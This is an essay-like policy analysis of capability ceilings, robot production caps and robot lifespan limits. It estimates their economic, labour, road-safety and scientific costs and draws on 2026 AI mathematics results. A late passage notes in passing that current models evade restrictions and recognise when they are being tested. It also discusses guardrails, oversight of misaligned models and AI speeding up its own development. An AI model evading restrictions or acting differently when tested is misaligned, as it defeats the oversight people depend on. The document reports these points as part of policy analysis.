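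Weak links strengthen the case for a ceiling. If they limited AI's contribution to growth to three points a year instead of ten, using AI would be justified under the first model only if the yearly risk of extinction were below 0.5% (3% ÷ 6). Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker who breaks one essential part of the economy can damage the rest.

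The 2023 models leave out safety research, which could make the same AI less dangerous if people waited. Jones acknowledges this and says delay may be best until the risk stops falling. The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, so they should accept less risk than the tables suggest.

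In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) is much more willing to take risks. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His analysis counts only people alive today and assumes that success could let them live for about 1,400 years, according to a LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. On a simple count of expected years, someone with 40 years left should accept a 97% chance of immediate death, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years. Bostrom's own models are more careful, but the arithmetic shows how heavily the result depends on the 1,400-year assumption. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would extend lives that much, or who cares about future generations, has much less reason to hurry. Even Bostrom often favours a brief pause just before full deployment.

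A government could also ask how much it would pay to avoid the risk. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of its scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

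The ten-year ceiling in the earlier example would cost about half a year's GDP in total. By this valuation, that cost would be worth paying if the ceiling reduced everyone's risk of death by about half a percentage point and the economy caught up quickly once it ended. Many AI researchers think the danger is much greater. It is harder to know whether the ceiling would reduce that danger, since a country that imposed a ceiling alone might bear the whole cost and remove little of the risk.

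### When slower adoption is worth the wait

A government could let developers build better AI but delay its use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast an economy should switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful. If the harm appears, some industries won't be able to switch back. Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and fewer industries will be stuck with the technology if one happens.

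In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times the value of what they produce with it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40 years.

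If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. Under the paper's formula, no industry switches for roughly the first 18 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, the best plan takes almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies a longer wait because the technology does more damage as it becomes more powerful. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay costs relatively little.

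The result about faster growth holds only if the damage is large. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. This seems unrealistic for AI, since developers discovered many of their agents' faults by using them. If using the technology reveals the danger, a few industries should start early so the others can learn from them.

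The argument supports a delay in particular industries better than a general ceiling. Companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each company's use of it by the amount of expected harm the company ignores. If regulators couldn't set a separate tax for each industry, they could keep AI out of the most dangerous industries for a fixed period and let the others use it. Schools, for example, could use a model that was still barred from power grids. But a delay wouldn't protect anyone from a model that escaped from the laboratory before any industry had adopted it.

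*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe would cost a laboratory's customers. In the scenario, the laboratory must reach each stage of development no more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake it. It first spends all its computing power on safety research, then follows its original development plan. Because computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts the plan a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for it, instead of half, and can keep using the rest for safety research.

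If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario's central estimate, they lose 4.1% under the cheapest version of the plan.

In the 13% case, customers get no services at all for the first two years. The average loss over five years looks small only because the services become much more valuable later. Hospitals and companies that depended on AI could hardly wait two years, so a real plan would have to keep some chips for them and accept slower safety research. The 75% figure and most of the other inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

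### What industrial robots did to output and jobs

For a production cap, the best evidence comes from factories. *Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) compared 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Companies that can use robots profitably may have been growing faster anyway, so the paper also used the share of each industry's 1980 jobs that involved tasks robots could later do. It estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, around 15% of that growth. It found no significant fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell.

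If governments had frozen the number of robots in 1993, output per hour in 2007 would have been about 5% lower by this estimate. The true loss may be smaller. In *Robots at Work? Pitfalls of Industry-Level Data* (2024), Stefan Bekhtiar, Benjamin Bittschi and Richard Sellner re-examined the data and found that the productivity effect was about half as large when they compared only industries that use robots heavily. The original comparison included industries with hardly any robots, which differ from robot-heavy industries such as carmaking in many other ways.

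Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found clearer harm to workers in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from local economic problems, they predicted each area's exposure from its mix of industries and how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. At that rate, a cap that kept out 100,000 robots would have saved about 330,000 jobs.

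That calculation is less certain than the local comparison it is based on. Areas with many robots did worse than areas with few, but they also produced cheaper goods that helped everyone else, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a model to estimate how much.

Studies of other countries are more encouraging:

- In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs made up for them. Most existing workers kept a job with the same employer, often doing different work, while fewer young people entered manufacturing.
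- In Japan, Daiji Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, found that a 1% fall in robot prices between 1978 and 2017 raised employment by 0.44%. Cheaper robots let factories expand enough to need more people.
- In Spain, Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, found that manufacturers that adopted robots increased output by 20–25% within four years and hired more people, while companies without robots lost jobs.

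The Spanish result helps explain why the other results disagree. A robot can create jobs in the factory that installs it and destroy more in a competing factory, so the total number of jobs depends on whether the whole industry sells more. Japan and Germany export many of the goods that their robots make, so some of the lost jobs may have been abroad.

A cap on robots is therefore an unreliable way to protect jobs. It would probably help some workers in the places most exposed to robots, but the country could lose jobs if its factories became uncompetitive. These studies also mostly cover robot arms doing repetitive factory work. Humanoids that could work in both warehouses and hospitals might displace people from both, leaving them fewer other jobs to move to. If so, the American results may be a better guide to the future than the German ones, but no country has enough humanoids to test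 this.

### The cost of delaying safer cars

A cap can also lead to more deaths if the machines are safer than the people they replace. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars would then have 0.72, or 3.28 fewer. If a cap kept 1,000 of these cars off the road for a year, and people instead drove the 50,000 miles each car would have driven, there would be 164 more injury crashes.

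| Human-driven miles that robotaxis would have replaced | Injury crashes with human drivers | Injury crashes with robotaxis | Crashes caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 | 7 | 33 |
| 50 million | 200 | 36 | 164 |
| 100 million | 400 | 72 | 328 |
| 1 billion | 4,000 | 720 | 3,280 |

The table assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. But robotaxis drive empty between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train. If 100 million robotaxi miles replaced only 60 million miles driven by people, the human drivers would have had 240 injury crashes and the robotaxis 72. The delay would then cause 168 crashes, about half the number in the table.

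Waymo did the comparison itself, and it covers only Waymo's cars on the roads where they have driven, so it doesn't show that a competitor's cars are as safe or that Waymo's would do as well in snow. The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk or very tired, so a robotaxi's advantage over a sober taxi driver is probably smaller.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Past crashes are also a poor guide to rare failures that could affect the whole fleet, such as a faulty update or a hijacking. An enemy that took over 100,000 cars could cause more injuries in an hour than the cars had prevented in years.

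A regulator could therefore set a low cap on unproven cars and raise it quickly for companies with good safety records. It could also limit how many cars receive an update on the same day, so that a faulty update doesn't reach all of them at once. Staggering updates would cost much less than keeping safer cars off the road.

### Scrapping a robot after four years

A fixed lifespan spreads a robot's price over fewer years. If the robot has no resale value, its yearly cost is:

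Yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−years))

Here, r is the yearly cost of capital, meaning the interest on a loan or the return the owner could have earned elsewhere. At a cost of capital of 8%, a $50,000 robot costs $7,451 a year if it lasts ten years and about twice as much, $15,096, if the owner must scrap it after four. Without interest, the yearly cost would increase from $5,000 to $12,500, or 2.5 times as much.

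| Hours of work per year | Cost per hour, ten-year life | Cost per hour, four-year life | Increase per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $7.45 | $15.10 | $7.65 |
| 2,000 | $3.73 | $7.55 | $3.82 |
| 4,000 | $1.86 | $3.77 | $1.91 |

For a robot that works two shifts a day, $1.91 an hour is small compared with a wage of $25, so the limit would rarely lead a company to hire a person instead. The limit matters more for a robot that works only a few hours a day, such as one that helps an elderly person at home.

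The extra cost is lower if owners would have replaced their robots early anyway. A robot that would have become obsolete after five years costs $12,523 a year without the limit, so a four-year limit adds about 21%. Falling robot prices also reduce the extra cost. If robots get 10% cheaper every year, a four-year limit raises the long-run cost of keeping one robot in service by 62%, compared with 103% at constant prices.

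If robots ran for four years instead of ten, keeping a million in service would take 250,000 new ones a year instead of 100,000. At $50,000 each, the additional 150,000 would cost $7.5 billion a year, or about 0.025% of US GDP, which is about $30 trillion. For 100 million robots, the additional cost would be $750 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP, and the factories would also need far more metal and energy.

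Most of this cost comes from scrapping bodies, which does little for safety if the software and memory survive. A renewable daily permission could cost a few dollars a year in server time and inspections. Even if inspections cost $500 a year, the permission would cost about one-fifteenth as much as scrapping the robot after four years. A regulator should therefore require early scrapping only for parts that become dangerous with age.

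### Who pays and who gains

| Group | Capability ceiling | Production cap | Four-year lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Keep jobs that better models would take, but may miss wage growth | Some factory workers and drivers keep their jobs | Gain a little, because robots cost more |
| Owners | AI companies lose expected profits | Owners of existing robots gain, and companies that can't get one lose | Pay about twice as much for each robot |
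| Consumers | Miss better services, but may pay less for existing ones | Pay more and wait longer | Pay slightly more |
| Incumbents | Leading laboratories lose their advantage | Companies with large fleets face less competition | Robot makers sell more |
| Countries that do not join | Get time to catch up | Attract factories | Can buy used robots cheaply |

Leading laboratories might lose more from a ceiling on AI capability than their customers would. If open-weight models trail the leaders by no more than a year, they would soon reach the ceiling too. Many companies could then sell equally capable models, and competition would push prices down. A ceiling could still help an established laboratory if the rules were so expensive to follow that new companies couldn't enter the market.

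A production cap makes robots scarce, so the owners of existing ones can charge more for what the robots do. People who would have used a cheaper taxi or a care robot lose out, often without knowing it, while the workers whose jobs the cap protects know they benefit and can campaign for it. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) describes such hidden costs of "saying no", which include lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. Thierer, a critic of precautionary rules, doesn't estimate the size of these costs for AI, but is right that they are easy to overlook.

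Countries outside an agreement could gain most from a capability ceiling. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival overtakes the leader about 12 months after the leader pauses alone. This figure is close to an assumption, since the model's settings already had the rival catching up in 12 months. Whatever the exact figure, a short pause does much more harm once the rival takes the lead, because the pausing country may then lose customers, skilled staff and military advantage on top of the growth it has already lost.

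A lifespan limit would create a smaller version of this problem. A four-year-old robot that is too old to use legally in its owner's country could still be worth $20,000 in a country without the limit. Letting the owner export it would reduce the yearly cost in the example from $15,096 to about $10,660, but would move the danger abroad. An export ban would be safer, but the robot's value abroad would tempt owners to smuggle it out.

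## What would the limits cost science?

Estimates of economic growth leave out much of what science would lose under a ceiling on AI capability, because a new theorem may add nothing to GDP for decades. A more direct test is to ask what would have happened to discoveries from 2026 under a ceiling. Some would only have been delayed until people found them by other means or governments raised the limit. If the ceiling were permanent, science would lose the discoveries that people and weaker models could not make.

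### Four results from 2026

Suppose governments had frozen AI capability at the start of 2026. The freeze would have affected at least four results from later that year.

| Result | Date | AI system | What people had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 20 May | Unreleased general-purpose OpenAI model | Barely improved the best known construction since 1946 |
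| Proof of the local smoothing conjecture | 18 October | Unnamed OpenAI model | Proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Unspecified version of Claude, with an Anthropic mathematician | Drafted a rival proof of 900 pages |
| Proteins that bind to chosen targets | 24 November | GPT-6.2, with help from specialised models | Designed proteins with specialised models |

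The type of ceiling matters as well as the date. OpenAI's models developed transformative mathematical abilities only after their loss fell below 0.8, so a limit at that level would probably have blocked the company's two proofs. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might not have blocked anything in the table, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of that.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only barely faster than n. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, doubling the number of points raises the number of pairs per point by about 1% (2^0.014 ≈ 1.01). OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics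 or aimed it at this problem (OpenAI, 2026).

The key tools came from algebraic number theory, where they had been standard for decades. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explains why people missed the idea. Somebody had to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, want to translate his construction into number theory, and know a specialised branch of that field. A person could have met all four conditions, so a ceiling would probably have delayed this discovery rather than prevented it. But nobody had met them in 80 years. The delay would also have held up other research, since the disproof had inspired further work by August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

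A program that knew only geometry would probably have missed the idea too. A weaker general model might have found it if somebody had asked the right question. In August, OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, solved ten open problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that two earlier models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions. But the people asking already knew which answer was right, and Bloom's second condition suggests how much that helps.

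The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Its proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the proof relies on a newly constructed differential equation, and OpenAI had a computer-checked version the next day. OpenAI hasn't named the model that found the proof, so outsiders can't tell whether a weaker one could have found it.

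People were already making progress on the Kakeya conjecture. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in three dimensions in 2025, after five decades of attempts by mathematicians, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) describes. They or others might well have proved more cases, but a proof in every dimension could have taken decades longer.

Delay can also waste work. The same OpenAI announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. IT之家 reports that hundreds of papers had relied on it. Under a ceiling, researchers would have kept relying on it.

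The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed. According to Anthropic, it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Three months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a full proof that he had found with Claude. Limiting AI to August's level might have allowed the partial result and blocked the full proof, though the August model might have succeeded with more attempts, especially with an expert's guidance.

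A ceiling on AI would have delayed the result by perhaps a year if a draft proof that mathematicians are still checking is correct, but the delay could have been decades if the draft has a fatal gap. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced the 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months before, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

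The proteins would have been the easiest result to replace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins for five targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). If each design has the same independent chance p of binding:

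Chance that at least one of n designs binds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an 11% success rate, a laboratory needs to test 20 designs for a 90% chance of at least one success. With a weaker tool that succeeded 5% of the time, it would need to test 45, but it would get the same kind of protein. For a difficult target, though, the weaker tool's success rate might be zero, and more tests wouldn't help.

### Answers without understanding

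A ceiling on AI may slow mathematics less than a count of solved problems suggests. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve important open problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they wrote that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. A solution has usually brought a new idea, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

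The computer-checkable version of the Riemann proof has 17 million lines. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen similarly complains that an AI-written paper explained routine steps at length but introduced the crucial one without comment. Yuen gained no understanding from the computer-checked proof.

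If the goal is understanding, people still have much of the work to do after an AI finds a proof, and limits on AI would not stop them from doing that work on the proofs they already have. But knowing only that a statement is true has some value too. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those consequences are now theorems.

Some AI proofs have also taught people something. Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". Human experts have worked through the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an October result about prime numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

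Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. That proof took decades and fills thousands of pages. However, many people learned to do research while working on it, and students get no such training from a machine that delivers the finished argument.

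ABC Color's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) notes that the medallists accept that AI can improve and speed up research. Their declaration does not call for a cap on AI. More careful publishing would be a simpler remedy for their complaints about rushed announcements and missing credit. OpenAI has started to do this. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

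The argument about understanding also applies much less to medicine. A drug that works helps patients even if nobody knows why it works, and patients who die while it is delayed can't benefit from it.

### Keeping the narrow tools

Aguirre's compromise would let scientists keep powerful narrow tools while governments limited general models. Chemistry offers good evidence for it. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) reports that the company's UMA models, which simulate how atoms behave, have identified many crystal forms of drug molecules and can simulate entire enzymes atom by atom. A drug's crystal form affects how a pill dissolves. These models can't plan a cyberattack or persuade people. Specialised biology models can likewise predict or design proteins without being able to run a laboratory.

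The 2026 results are evidence against the compromise. One general model did protein design that scientists had usually left to specialised models, and another connected two distant fields to solve the unit distance problem. The protein work is weaker evidence because specialised models still did part of it. It suggests that general models are most useful for choosing an approach and combining tools, which scientists can also do, though more slowly.

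That lost speed matters less when an experiment has to follow. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents that analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents connected the effects of disrupted genes with the scientific literature and suggested biological mechanisms for researchers to test. If people needed four weeks for the same analysis and the tests took a year, the project would take only about 8% longer. Mathematics has no experiments to wait for, so losing general models would slow research there much more.

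Narrow tools are also hard to tell from general ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better solutions to problems whose solutions a program can score. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve relies on a general language model to propose solutions, though it otherwise looks like a modest, specialised tool that a ceiling should permit.

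For mathematics, a limit on what a model can do with its answers might work better than a limit on its generality. A laboratory could run a strong general model on computers with no internet connection and release only proofs that a checking program had accepted. The check doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy, so mathematicians could use the results even if the model was misaligned. This would preserve most of the mathematical benefit, but somebody would still have to build the dangerous model and keep it from being stolen.

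### Laboratory robots

A newly designed protein still has to be made and tested. Laboratory robots can do much of this work, so limits on robots could slow discoveries even if governments did not limit AI models.

If a laboratory wants to test 1,000 designs and each robot can test 50 a week, four robots would finish in five weeks and one would take 20. A production cap that left the laboratory with one robot instead of four would delay the results by 15 weeks without changing them. If governments auctioned permits, universities would have to bid against warehouses, which can often earn money from a robot sooner. Exempting research robots would avoid this, but regulators would still need to check what automated laboratories make, since the same equipment could help someone produce a dangerous organism.

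A four-year lifespan would probably cost laboratories less than a tight cap. Scrapping a $200,000 robot after four years instead of ten would add about $30,600 a year at an 8% cost of capital, or about $12 a test at 2,500 tests a year. Interruptions could be more serious. A replacement robot may handle samples slightly differently, so scientists would have to repeat some tests to check that old and new results were comparable. If a robot's permission expired over a weekend, the cells it was feeding might die. A laboratory could avoid both problems by replacing robots between experiments and having someone on call.

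### What a research ban would stop

A ban on research into better algorithms would affect science more widely than a limit on training would. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty includes such a ban, concede that it would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, possibly for decades.

Scientists could keep using the tools they have, but it would be hard to improve them without also helping general AI, which the ban is meant to prevent. Meta recently released a faster version of UMA, for example. If a future speed-up used a method that also made language models cheaper to train, a regulator would have to either allow the method and weaken the ban or block it and hold back chemistry. The same problem arises in theoretical computer science, where the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis may lead to faster algorithms for many problems, and nobody can know in advance whether AI training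 will be one of them.

The ban could also slow the safety research that is supposed to make it unnecessary. Researchers who have only models too weak to recognise a test can't learn how to test models that can tell they are being tested. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues has to be at least as capable as the agent it supervises, so researchers couldn't try it on superhuman agents while everyone stayed below the ceiling. Research into how models work might be illegal if it also revealed how to make them more capable.

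A freeze would let safety researchers study the same models for years instead of starting again with new ones every few months. They would have plenty to study, because today's models already evade restrictions and recognise tests. A freeze of a few years would probably help safety research more than it hurt it. Over several decades, researchers might run out of useful things to learn from old models. Governments could then allow a few stronger models in secure laboratories for safety research alone, although those laboratories would become obvious targets for thieves.

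### The feedback a ceiling is meant to slow

The main reason to accept these losses to science is that AI has started to speed up its own development. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, based on an 11-week review of internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

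METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and barring it from Anthropic's research would reduce the pace to 1.2, a cut of 40%. But Lorica notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4 times, with the same 80% share, barring AI would slow progress by only about 23%.

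Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but unless governments demand access, they will have to set policy on evidence they haven't seen.

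METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but isn't confident that it would have recognised one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolates a long way from about a year of data from one company. But even if progress only stays at twice its old pace, models would make two years of progress at the old pace while a government spent a year writing a ceiling. Science would also lose about twice as much improvement in its tools for each year under a ceiling as it would have at the old pace.

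It would be hard to set a ceiling that stops this feedback but allows the discoveries, because both depend on similar abilities. Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable. It also considers the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. That would ease concern about many dangers, but much less about this one, since AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming. A ceiling low enough to prevent the acceleration would probably also have prevented most of the year's famous proofs.

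Restricting how laboratories use their models could better separate AI development from other research. Kaplan proposes a delay before a laboratory uses a new model to develop its successor. Mathematicians and biologists could still use the model immediately, so the delay would slow science very little. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on the model, because the same assistant can write code for both a physics simulation and a training run. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working on its own, so inspectors would have to examine what employees asked their assistants to do as well as what autonomous agents did.
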